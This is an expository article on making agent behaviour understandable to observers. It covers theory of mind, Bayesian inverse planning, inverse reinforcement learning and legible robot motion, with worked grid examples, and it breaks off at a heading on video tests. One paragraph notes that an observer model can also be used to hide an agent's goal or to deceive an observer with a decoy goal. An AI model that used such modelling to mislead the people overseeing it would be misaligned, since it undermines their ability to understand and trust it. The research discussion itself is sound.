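# Making agent behaviour understandable by modelling the observer: theory of mind, inverse reinforcement learning and their costs

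## What makes an agent's behaviour understandable to someone watching

An agent's behaviour is interpretable when someone watching can tell what the agent is trying to do. This matters in robotics, automated planning and reinforcement learning, wherever a machine acts near people who can judge its goals only from its movements. Researchers in these fields have built methods for choosing actions that an observer will interpret correctly, and most of these methods rely on a model of how the observer reasons.

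In the standard example, a robot and a person are clearing a table together, and the person tries to tell from the movement of the robot's hand whether it will pick up a green object or a red one. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares two ways of reaching for the green object. Moving the hand straight towards it is efficient, but the first part of the path would suit the red object about as well, so the person has to wait to find out. Bending the path away from the red object makes it longer, but lets the person tell the goal almost at once. Motion that reveals its goal early can improve people's trust in a robot, their comfort and their sense of safety, according to the literature review in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025).

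### Agent, observer and observer model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task using states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and usually a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm and the objects. An action is something the agent can do next, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each following state. A reward is a number that scores what happens, for instance +1 for holding the green object. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An optimal policy earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

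A goal is the outcome that earns the reward. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) makes the goal part of the MDP. The environment draws a goal at random at the start of each episode, and that goal determines the episode's rewards but not the transition probabilities. The agent knows its goal, but an observer has to infer it. Because each goal specifies one reward function from a set, methods for inferring goals are very similar to methods for inferring rewards.

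The observer is the person or machine that watches the agent and draws inferences about it. The observer model is the agent's or its designer's description of how the observer does this. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, lists what such a model may have to cover: the observer's idea of the agent's beliefs, goals, capabilities and rewards, what the observer can see, and how much computation the observer can manage. If the agent and the observer differ on any of these, a sensible plan can look senseless to the observer. All the work in the survey assumes a passive observer, but a real one might move to get a better view, or step in to help or obstruct the agent.

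An agent's behaviour is interpretable, in the sense used here, when an observer can understand it without seeing the agent's internals. In machine learning, "interpretability" often refers instead to inspecting those internals, such as the weights and activations of a neural network. A system can have either kind without the other. An engineer may understand every line of a motion planner that still baffles the person standing next to the robot, and an opaque network may drive an arm whose every reach is easy to understand. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) calls the behavioural kind "behavioral intelligibility". Intelligible behaviour is also a form of communication. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that it matters most when the agent and the observer have no explicit channel between them. Chakraborti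 and colleagues point out that when such a channel exists, speech or a mixed-reality display can do some of the communicating.

### Legibility, predictability and explicability

By 2018 authors were using "legible", "predictable", "explicable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguished the terms by what the observer already knows and what remains uncertain. They illustrated the distinctions with small gridworlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards.

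*Legibility* concerns the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. In one gridworld with three possible goals, an agent can start along a route compatible with all three or take one whose first moves point to a single goal. In the survey, legibility is measured by the number of goals the observer would still consider possible given the behaviour seen so far. A legible plan makes that number as small as possible while still reaching the agent's own goal. "Transparent" planning, according to the survey, is the same idea under another name.

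*Explicability* applies when the observer knows the goal, and measures how close the plan comes to what the observer expects. In the gridworld example, the observer expects the agent to go straight to the goal. But the agent has an arm sticking out that might hit the wall, so it may do better on a different route. An observer who overlooks the arm would think that route needlessly bad. An explicable plan has to solve both the problem the agent faces and the one the observer thinks it faces.

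*Predictability* also takes the goal as known, but the count to minimise is now the number of ways to finish the plan. In the last gridworld, several routes are equally good. One first move leaves a single way to continue, so the observer can foresee everything that follows, while other first moves leave two.

These gridworlds also show that behaviour can have one of these properties without another. Every route in the predictability example is explicable, because the observer considers each one optimal, but only one is predictable. Conversely, once the agent with the protruding arm is on its way, an observer can foresee the rest of the route and still find the route as a whole odd. The plan of the robot on the table is legible but not very explicable, because a person who already knew that the hand was going for the green object would have no reason to expect it to swing to the side.

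Predictability, legibility and explicability are all matters of degree, and they also depend on timing. Predictability concerns the remaining part of the plan, so it no longer applies once the plan is over. Legibility also loses most of its use at that point, because the final state usually reveals the goal. Explicability can rise or fall during the plan, because a strange first step may make sense after the third, and a plan that starts well may end somewhere unexpected.

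Robotics papers use "predictable" to mean very nearly what the 2018 survey calls "explicable". Dragan and Srinivasa define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect given the goal. Predictability and explicability coincide when the observer expects exactly one path, as with a hand that ought to go straight to its target, and differ when several paths look equally good. Earlier writers had treated legibility as a result of predictability, but Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two are different and often contradictory properties. Later robotics papers have kept their usage of "predictable". *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the most predictable path with the lowest-cost one, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* scores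 predictability by how probable the completed movement was, given the goal.

In the older usage, predictability and legibility differ in the direction of the observer's inference. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when someone sees a person pouring coffee beans into a grinder and infers that the person wants coffee. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, such as the beans going into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, which people take care to make clear when others have to read it but not in a diary. Predictable motion is not automatically legible once there are two objects on the table. Researchers long assumed that it was, because with only one object the expected movement also reveals the goal.

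An agent can use the same observer model that helps it be clear to hide its intentions or deceive the observer. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility, since the agent tries to keep as many candidate goals plausible as it can, and hiding a plan as the inverse of predictability. They call behaviour "secure" only if the observer sees the same thing whichever candidate goal is real, so that an adversary who reruns the planning algorithm learns nothing. Deception may go further and make a decoy goal look more likely than the true one.

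### First-order and second-order theory of mind

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) defines theory of mind as the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires, capabilities, goals and other mental states to others. The person at the table uses first-order theory of mind when she watches the hand and concludes that the robot is after the green object. One way to describe her reasoning is as inverse planning, which means inferring what goal would make the observed actions sensible.

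In second-order theory of mind, the robot, or the engineer who wrote its planner, also has a model of what the person thinks the robot is doing. This model is enough to evaluate a movement by computing what the person would conclude from it. To produce a legible movement, the planner must also search for a path that leads the person to the right conclusion. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this as going from "I can tell that you believe I am grasping this" to knowing how to make the person believe it. More recent systems for groups of learning agents compute first- and second-order models together. Li (2026), in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, reviews one such framework, in which each agent estimates its peers' goals and what those peers believe about its own goals.

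An observer can also model the actor's model of the observer. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that people who demonstrate something on purpose rely on an understanding, shared with the observer, that they mean to convey something. This shared understanding gives significance to a pause or an exaggerated gesture. The robot on the table needs fewer layers of modelling, because Dragan and Srinivasa's observer assumes that it is moving efficiently towards something and never considers that it might be signalling.

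Çelikok and colleagues tested whether a computer benefits from assuming that people have a model of it. Ten people played a version of Twenty Questions in which the computer tried to guess each player's target word by asking yes-or-no questions about whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the computer assumed that the answers reflected only a fixed relevance for each word. The other assumed that the player had a model of the computer and chose answers to steer its next question. Over 20 target words, players did better with the second version, and the difference became statistically significant after 12 questions. The sample was small and the game simple, but the result suggests that people plan their signals around the listener and that a listener does better by allowing for this.

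### Whose reward, and who infers it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward function that an observed agent is optimising. In most IRL literature, the machine does the inferring. For example, a robot watches a person make coffee every morning and infers that the person values coffee. The aim is to help the person, and the robot's own behaviour need not be clear to anyone.

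Work on interpretable behaviour reverses the usual roles in IRL. The robot acts, the person watches, and the designer models the person as doing something like IRL on the robot. IRL serves as a mathematical stand-in for the person's theory of mind, with no assumption that she actually runs an algorithm. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes this use of both IRL and inverse planning. In the paper's own model, a demonstrator wants an observer to learn a reward function, and so reasons about what the observer would infer from each possible demonstration.

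In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot is again the observer, as is usual. The paper sets up a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human may do best by giving up some immediate reward to show the robot what matters, which makes the human's actions informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to legible robot motion, because both methods model the observer's inference and compute actions that lead the observer to the correct answer.

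### The claim of 2018

Strouse and colleagues wrote that earlier approaches to sharing intentions all optimise behaviour against "a known model of an observer", where the observer either has a theory of mind or does some form of inverse reinforcement learning. The four works they cite are the 2013 paper by Dragan and colleagues, the 2016 papers by Ho and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), a psychological study of how teachers choose examples and how learners interpret them.

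| Work | Who acts | Who watches | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | A robot | A person | The goal of a movement |
| Ho and colleagues | A human demonstrator | A person or an IRL algorithm | A reward function |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A human | A robot | The human's reward function |
| Shafto and colleagues | A teacher | A learner | A concept |

Of the four cited works, only the one by Dragan and colleagues concerns a machine that makes itself clear to a person. The other three study human demonstrators and teachers, though they share its mathematical structure, in which an actor chooses behaviour by considering what an observer will infer from it. The list therefore provides less evidence about how engineers make machines understandable than four citations suggest.

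The scope of "all" is also open to question. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on learning observer models for robot arms, independently supports the claim, since the legible-motion methods it discusses all score a movement with an explicit observer model that engineers built by hand. But Dragan and Srinivasa mention older techniques that never compute an observer's inference, such as keeping the robot visible to the person or borrowing the principle of anticipation from animation. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe planning research in which the observer model is unknown at the start and the system learns it from people's feedback, which fits poorly with the word "known".

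The claim matters because Strouse and colleagues built a method on it, information regularisation, that needs neither an explicit model of the observer nor interaction with one. They expected the method to be useful where interactive training (practice with the agent's eventual partner or observer) is expensive or dangerous, and gave costly robots and financial trading as examples. Later sections check the claim against the works cited for it and against methods it leaves out, then discuss how far an agent can do without an observer model.

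## How a model observer infers a goal from actions

An observer model has to be precise enough to run as a program. A standard choice is Bayesian inverse planning, which models an observer who has a list of goals the agent might be pursuing, predicts how an agent with each goal would act, and compares those predictions with the agent's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, liken this to vision. An observer works back from actions to a goal much as the visual system works back from an image to a scene, which is the reverse of a graphics program computing an image from a description of a scene.

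### The calculation step by step

The observer starts with a set of candidate goals and a prior, P(g), which is the probability it assigns to each goal g before the agent moves. If a robot could be about to fetch either of two objects on a table and the observer has no other information, each goal gets 0.5. An observer that has watched the robot fetch red objects all morning might start with a higher probability for the red one.

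Next, the observer solves the task once for each goal. This means finding the value Q(s, a; g) of every action a in every state s, which is the total reward that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a; g) = R(s, a; g) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′; g)

Here R(s, a; g) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′; g) is the value of the best action available in s′. Dynamic programming solves these equations by starting from rough values and updating them until they stop changing.

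The third step turns values into action probabilities. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. An observer who expected that would have to rule out a goal for good after a single slip. Most models therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g))

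The sum in the denominator runs over all actions a′ available in s and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. The probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent takes it e^β times as often, or about 2.7 times when β is 1. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) justify this formula on the grounds that, among all action probabilities with the same average value, the Boltzmann probabilities have the highest entropy and so build in the fewest further assumptions. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent.

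Finally, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed actions:

P(g | actions so far) ∝ P(g) × P(a₀ | s₀, g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every goal.

The observer can also use the probabilities it has assigned to the goals to predict the agent's future actions. For each goal, it multiplies the probability of an action under that goal by the goal's current probability, then adds up the products.

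### Two goals on a grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid. Goal A is at (−2, 3) and goal B at (2, 3). The agent can move up, left or right, and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. There is no discounting, β is 1, and the observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5.

Goal A is five steps away, two to the left and three up. If the agent wants A and moves left, it has four more steps to take, so the value of "left" is −5. The value of "up" is also −5. Moving right leaves six more steps, so the value of "right" is −7. The Boltzmann formula then gives "left" and "up" a probability of 1 / (2 + e⁻²) = 0.468 each, and "right" gets the remaining 0.063. For an agent that wants B, the figures for "left" and "right" are swapped.

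| First move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Observer's probability for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.88 |
| Up | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.12 |

The 0.88 is 0.468 divided by the sum of 0.468 and 0.063, because the equal priors cancel. A second move to the left has the same two probabilities as the first, so it raises the odds in favour of A from about 7.4:1 to about 55:1, and the observer's probability for A to 0.98.

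Each of these moves to the left lies on a shortest path to A. Going left twice and then up three times takes five steps, and so does going up three times and then left twice. But an agent that goes up first leaves the observer's probability for A at 0.50 for three moves and raises it to 0.88 only with the fourth. Going left first makes the goal clear sooner without lengthening the path, unlike the bent reach across the table, which made the robot's path longer. An agent that only counts steps would still have no reason to prefer going left first.

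The answer depends on the observer's assumptions as well as on the moves. After one move to the left, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), which is 0.73 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 2. If β is 1 and the observer starts out 90% sure of B, one move to the left raises the probability of A only to 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.86. A later section covers what happens when an agent gets these assumptions wrong.

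Bayes' rule also compares only the goals on the list, so this observer cannot conclude that the agent wants something else. A third move to the left would carry the agent past A's column and add two steps to its route. This is a poor move for either goal, yet the probability of A would still rise from 0.982 to 0.989, because at that point an agent heading for B would have had two good moves and an agent heading for A only one.

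### Comparisons with human judgements

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's inferences follow this pattern. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three marked goals. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of them. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The experimenters made 99 animations by varying the position of one goal, the dot's path and the shape of a wall that stuck up from the bottom edge.

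The wall showed whether people consider what the dot could have done instead. In some mazes the wall was solid, so the way round it was the shortest route to both the upper-right and the lower-right goal, and people rated these two about equally. In others the wall had a gap, and when the dot went round the wall anyway, people gave the lower-right goal a much lower rating. Inverse planning predicts this, because a dot heading for that goal would have taken the shorter route through the gap.

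Baker and colleagues compared four models. The simplest was the one worked through above, with a single fixed goal. The second let the agent change its goal with a small probability after each step. The third, the subgoal model, let the agent visit one place on the way to another. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the latest move and picked the goal the agent had just moved towards.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer paths and rated which goal the dot had "in mind" at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched the dot travel to a goal from one or more starting points and then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new one. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings on animations that weren't used to fit the model.

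| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model had the lowest correlation in all three experiments, though in the second its difference from the subgoal model was not statistically significant. It could treat detours only as noise. It also inferred the same goal at every point on a finished path, whereas people thought the dot might have changed its mind. In the third experiment, it predicted a direct route even after the dot had repeatedly detoured through the same square. This matters for agents that try to make their goals clear, because assuming a fixed goal is a common simplification, which Strouse and colleagues also make. An observer who allows for changes of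 mind gives less weight to old evidence, so a revealing first move may remain convincing for less time than the fixed-goal model predicts.

The correlation of 0.97 does little to favour inverse planning over the rule of thumb, which scored 0.96, because the two give nearly the same answer on most paths. The evidence that separates them comes mainly from the mazes with a gap, at points where the latest moves suited two goals equally well. People still rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other because of the dot's earlier route. The inverse-planning models reproduced this preference, but the rule of thumb did not.

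No single model matched people's ratings best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal the agent has. They found that the model closest to people's ratings in each experiment also best explained the dot's movements in that experiment. The test conditions favoured the models. The participants came from one university's subject pool and were told that the dot was a purposeful agent, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. A person watching a real robot may have to guess whether it has a purpose and what its possible goals are.

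### Adding beliefs to the observer model

The 2009 models assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), the observer must infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

In one of the study's scenarios, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building. A model could not infer this if its list of possible goals contained only the trucks present.

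The model replaces the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state and keeps a probability for each way the rest might be. For a single action a, the observer's inference has this form:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, w | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | w) × P(b₀, d, w)

Here w is the state of the world, o is what the agent sees, b₀ and b₁ are its beliefs before and after seeing o, and d stands for its desires. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, the chance that the agent sees o in that world, the chance that it updates its beliefs from b₀ to b₁, and the Boltzmann probability that it then acts as it did.

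In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. The full model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent always knew the true state of the world correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version with no penalty for walking correlated at 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A rule based on the direction of movement nearly matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires.

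In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online inferred the locations of three food carts that only the agent could see. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. None of the alternatives exceeded 0.63, even though the movement rule had 48 weights fitted to the data. This is better evidence for a model of the agent's mind than the first experiment, because the full model carried over to a new question while the movement rule had to be refitted.

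Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the first experiment because those scenarios did not fit a rational agent, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. The full model also takes far more computation. Exact planning with partial observation is intractable in general, and the study used approximate solvers even for these small mazes. The neural networks described in a later section avoid some of this computation by learning from examples to predict what agents do.

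### From goals to reward functions

Inverse planning with goals needs a list of candidates, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) considers all possible reward functions. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function describes an agent's preferences compactly and often remains useful when the situation changes. For example, knowing that the agent wants A lets an observer work out what it would do from another square, which would not be possible from memorising the moves "left, left, up, up, up" alone.

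Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and number the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 everywhere. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1. The value of following the policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Oh complete the derivation. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, so P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state and for every other action a. Substituting for V gives the condition

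(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

A reward of zero in every state always passes this test, because then every action is equally good. To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards. They also capped the size of any single reward, since otherwise multiplying all rewards by a large number could widen the gap without limit. These preferences are heuristics, and the observed behaviour does not show that the agent's real reward has these properties. For problems with too many states to list, they described the reward as a weighted sum of features. A third algorithm works from sample trajectories when the full policy is unknown.

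Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do well without finding the right reward. Their example is driving, where it is hard to write down how much each consideration should count. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w holds the unknown weights. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π.

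Suppose the features of a drive are collisions and lane changes, and the expert averages no collisions and three lane changes per trip. Ignoring discounting, any policy with the same averages earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the averages differ slightly, the reward can differ only slightly, as long as the weights are limited in size. In each round, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert most clearly outperforms all the policies found so far, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes few rounds and that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

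This guarantee is enough for a machine that only has to drive. It is less useful for modelling a person who watches a robot, because the aim there is to predict what the person will conclude.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept the uncertainty instead of settling on one answer. They gave every reward function a prior probability, used the Boltzmann formula for the chance of each observed action, and applied Bayes' rule:

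P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, R)

Because infinitely many reward functions are possible, their algorithm samples from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves through the space of reward functions in small random steps and spends more time among the more probable ones. A machine can then act on the result by planning for the average of the sampled rewards.

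Bayesian IRL uses the same formula as goal inference, with R in place of g. In the grid example, goal A stands for the reward function "−1 per step until the agent reaches A", and goal B for the same function with B in place of A. If the prior gives each of these two functions 0.5 and every other reward function zero, Bayesian IRL returns 0.88 after one move to the left. Goal inference is therefore IRL over a small set of rewards. Using a small set takes little computation, since the observer solves only one planning problem per goal, but the result doesn't show how many other rewards would have explained the same moves.

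### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In the grid, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Each step has a reward of −1, so a route of n steps from (0, 0) to A has a total reward of −n. Suppose we assign any number f(s) to each square s, and add to the reward of every move the number for the square the agent enters minus the number for the square it leaves. The numbers for the squares between (0, 0) and A cancel, because the agent both enters and leaves them, so the total becomes −n + f(A) − f(0, 0). The added amount is the same for every route to A, so the shortest routes remain the best whatever numbers we choose.

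Watching an imperfect agent for longer does not help to tell these rewards apart, because the agent makes the same mistakes equally often under all of them. From any square s, the change adds f(A) − f(s) to the value of every action, and equal additions cancel in the Boltzmann formula.

The scale of the rewards is just as hard to infer. An agent with β = 1 and a reward of −3 per step has the same action probabilities as one with β = 3 and a reward of −1 per step, because the formula contains only the product of β and the values. An observer therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences pursued carelessly from weaker ones pursued more carefully.

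An observer can also explain a path by adding subgoals. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough chain of subgoals can fit any path perfectly. For example, the observer could explain a slight drift on someone's walk home by supposing that they wanted to stand on that exact piece of pavement. Their subgoal model avoids most such explanations by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so the observer accepts a subgoal only if it accounts for a large or repeated detour.

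### Rewards and rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, whatever process turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. They argue that even complete knowledge of it does not show how much of the behaviour comes from what the agent wants and how much from how it plans.

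Three agents on the grid could all go left twice and then up three times. The first is trying to reach A and plans well. The second earns 1 for every step it spends away from A but plans as badly as possible, so it takes the shortest route to A, where its earnings stop. The third has no goal and always makes these five moves. Someone who wanted to help these agents would have to treat each one differently, even though they behave identically.

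Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot solve this problem by choosing the simplest explanation, because simplicity favours the wrong ones. Describing the agent as a fixed habit with no reward takes hardly more information than describing its policy, and so does describing it as a perfect planner whose reward is to do whatever the policy does. A realistic account of a person, with both preferences and characteristic mistakes, is likely to be more complicated than either. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about how the agent plans, which observing more behaviour cannot supply. Çelikok and colleagues likewise call the learning problem in IRL ill-posed unless it takes the demonstrator's planning algorithm into account.

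The argument is most serious for machines designed to learn what people want. A robot designed to make its goal clear has an easier task, because its goal is given and it only has to predict what a person will conclude. People do make assumptions, and in the maze experiments they mostly assumed the agent was competent. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people may even expect rational behaviour in areas where humans do not behave rationally. A predictable mistake like this does not make an observer model less accurate, as long as the model includes it.

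Applications of IRL avoid the problem by fixing the planner and allowing only a few possible rewards. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models that had to choose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers assumed Boltzmann-rational choices among eight phrases and inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and projecting a particular balance between the two. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to being informative than to being kind. In open models trained on human or synthetic feedback, the weights shifted most during the first quarter of that training. On choices not used for fitting, the inferred weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights.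 The inferred weights therefore carry some information, but they describe the language models only in terms of the three motives included in the formula.

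## Robot motion that reveals its goal early

A robot with a model of how a person infers its goal can search for the movement that lets the modelled person identify the goal soonest. In 2013, Dragan and colleagues used such a model to score how well a reaching movement reveals its target. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), then built a planner that raises this score step by step. The modelled observer closely resembles the one on the grid, but it watches a continuous path instead of separate moves.

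### The legibility score

The model begins with a cost C, which stands for the effort a person expects the robot to save. In most of their examples Dragan and Srinivasa use

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

Here ξ is the trajectory, which gives the robot's position at each time t, and ξ′ is its velocity. If the duration is fixed, the trajectory between two points that minimises C[ξ] is a straight line at constant speed. As in the Boltzmann formula, a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as C[ξ] rises, so P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]). The predictability score is also exp(−C[ξ]).

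This observer model has no beliefs to track and needs no training data. Dragan and Srinivasa justify it with the principle of rational action, a theory from developmental psychology that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. They cite evidence that infants already interpret movement this way, and that six-and-a-half-month-olds attribute goals to a humanoid robot as well as to people. For a hand crossing an empty table, an efficient path is plausibly a short, direct one. The simple cost function also saves computation, because a formula gives the lowest-cost way to finish from any point, so the planner can work in real time even for an arm with seven joints.

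To infer the goal, the observer needs the probability of the path so far under each candidate. Dragan and Srinivasa consider all the paths from the start to a goal, weight each by exp(−C), and ask what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the observed stretch. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so they use Laplace's method, which replaces each sum by a constant times the weight of the cheapest path in it. Bayes' rule then gives

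P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − D(x; G)) / exp(−D(s; G))

P(G) is the prior probability of goal G, s is the starting point, x is the present position, and D(x; G) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from x to G. The fraction compares the lowest-cost trip that includes the observed stretch with the lowest-cost trip overall. A goal becomes less probable as the detour grows for a robot heading there. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels and leaves exp(D(s; G) − D(x; G)), which measures how much nearer the robot has come to each goal.

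The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, because the end of any path reveals the goal. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration, which falls steadily to zero.

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0), its target is at (1, 3), and a rival object is at (−1, 3). The movement lasts one unit of time, D is half the squared distance to the goal, and the two objects have equal priors. The formula then simplifies to odds of e^(2x) in favour of the target, where x is now only the hand's sideways position. The table compares the straight path with one that moves forward at the same speed but bulges half a unit to the right at its midpoint.

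| Part of the movement completed | Probability of the target, straight path | Probability of the target, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Three quarters | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The bend raises the legibility score from 0.65 to 0.77 and increases the cost by about 13%, from 5 to 5.67. The straight path is still the most predictable because it has the lowest cost. The bent path is more legible because swinging right is a small detour for a robot heading for the right-hand object but a larger one for a robot heading for the left-hand object.

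Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, describe when the most efficient path to a goal is also the most legible. This happens if the efficient path would make no sense for any other goal, as when a robot in a corridor could be heading for either end. It can also happen in a crowded scene. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a bend either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

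### Bending the path and stopping

The planner represents the trajectory as a list of waypoints and starts from the cheapest path. In each round it computes the gradient, which shows how moving each waypoint slightly would change the legibility score. It then moves the waypoints in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. With two equally likely goals and the squared-velocity cost, the gradient at time t is proportional to

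f(t) × P(target) × P(rival) × (target − rival)

The final factor is an arrow from the rival object to the target, so every waypoint moves away from the rival. The push is strongest early in the movement and where the observer is least sure. Before applying the push, the planner spreads it over neighbouring waypoints to keep the path smooth.

The exaggeration in the robot's motion, a standard principle of animation, follows from the observer's comparison between goals. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program it into the planner. The path needs a larger bend when objects stand close together, because the same sideways movement does less to show which one the hand is reaching for. If there are obstacles, the planner may send the hand closer to one than a person would expect in order to make the target clear. Gradient ascent is also not guaranteed to find the best path, since different starting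 paths can lead to different local optima.

The arrow in the gradient never shrinks to zero, so the planner has no point at which to stop. In the example above, the modelled observer would give the target a probability of 0.998 if the hand were three units to the right of its start, compared with 0.88 if the hand had reached the target. A person watching the hand fly past the object might decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal, but the modelled observer, like the one on the grid, cannot draw either conclusion.

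Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a "trust region", a limit B on the path's cost C[ξ]. The planner maximises legibility subject to C[ξ] ≤ B. Once the cost reaches B, the planner removes the part of each update to the path that would raise the cost further, but the planner can still move the bend along the path. The limit keeps the robot to paths for which the observer model is believable, but it doesn't correct the model, and the designer has to find a suitable B for each situation.

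### Tests with videos

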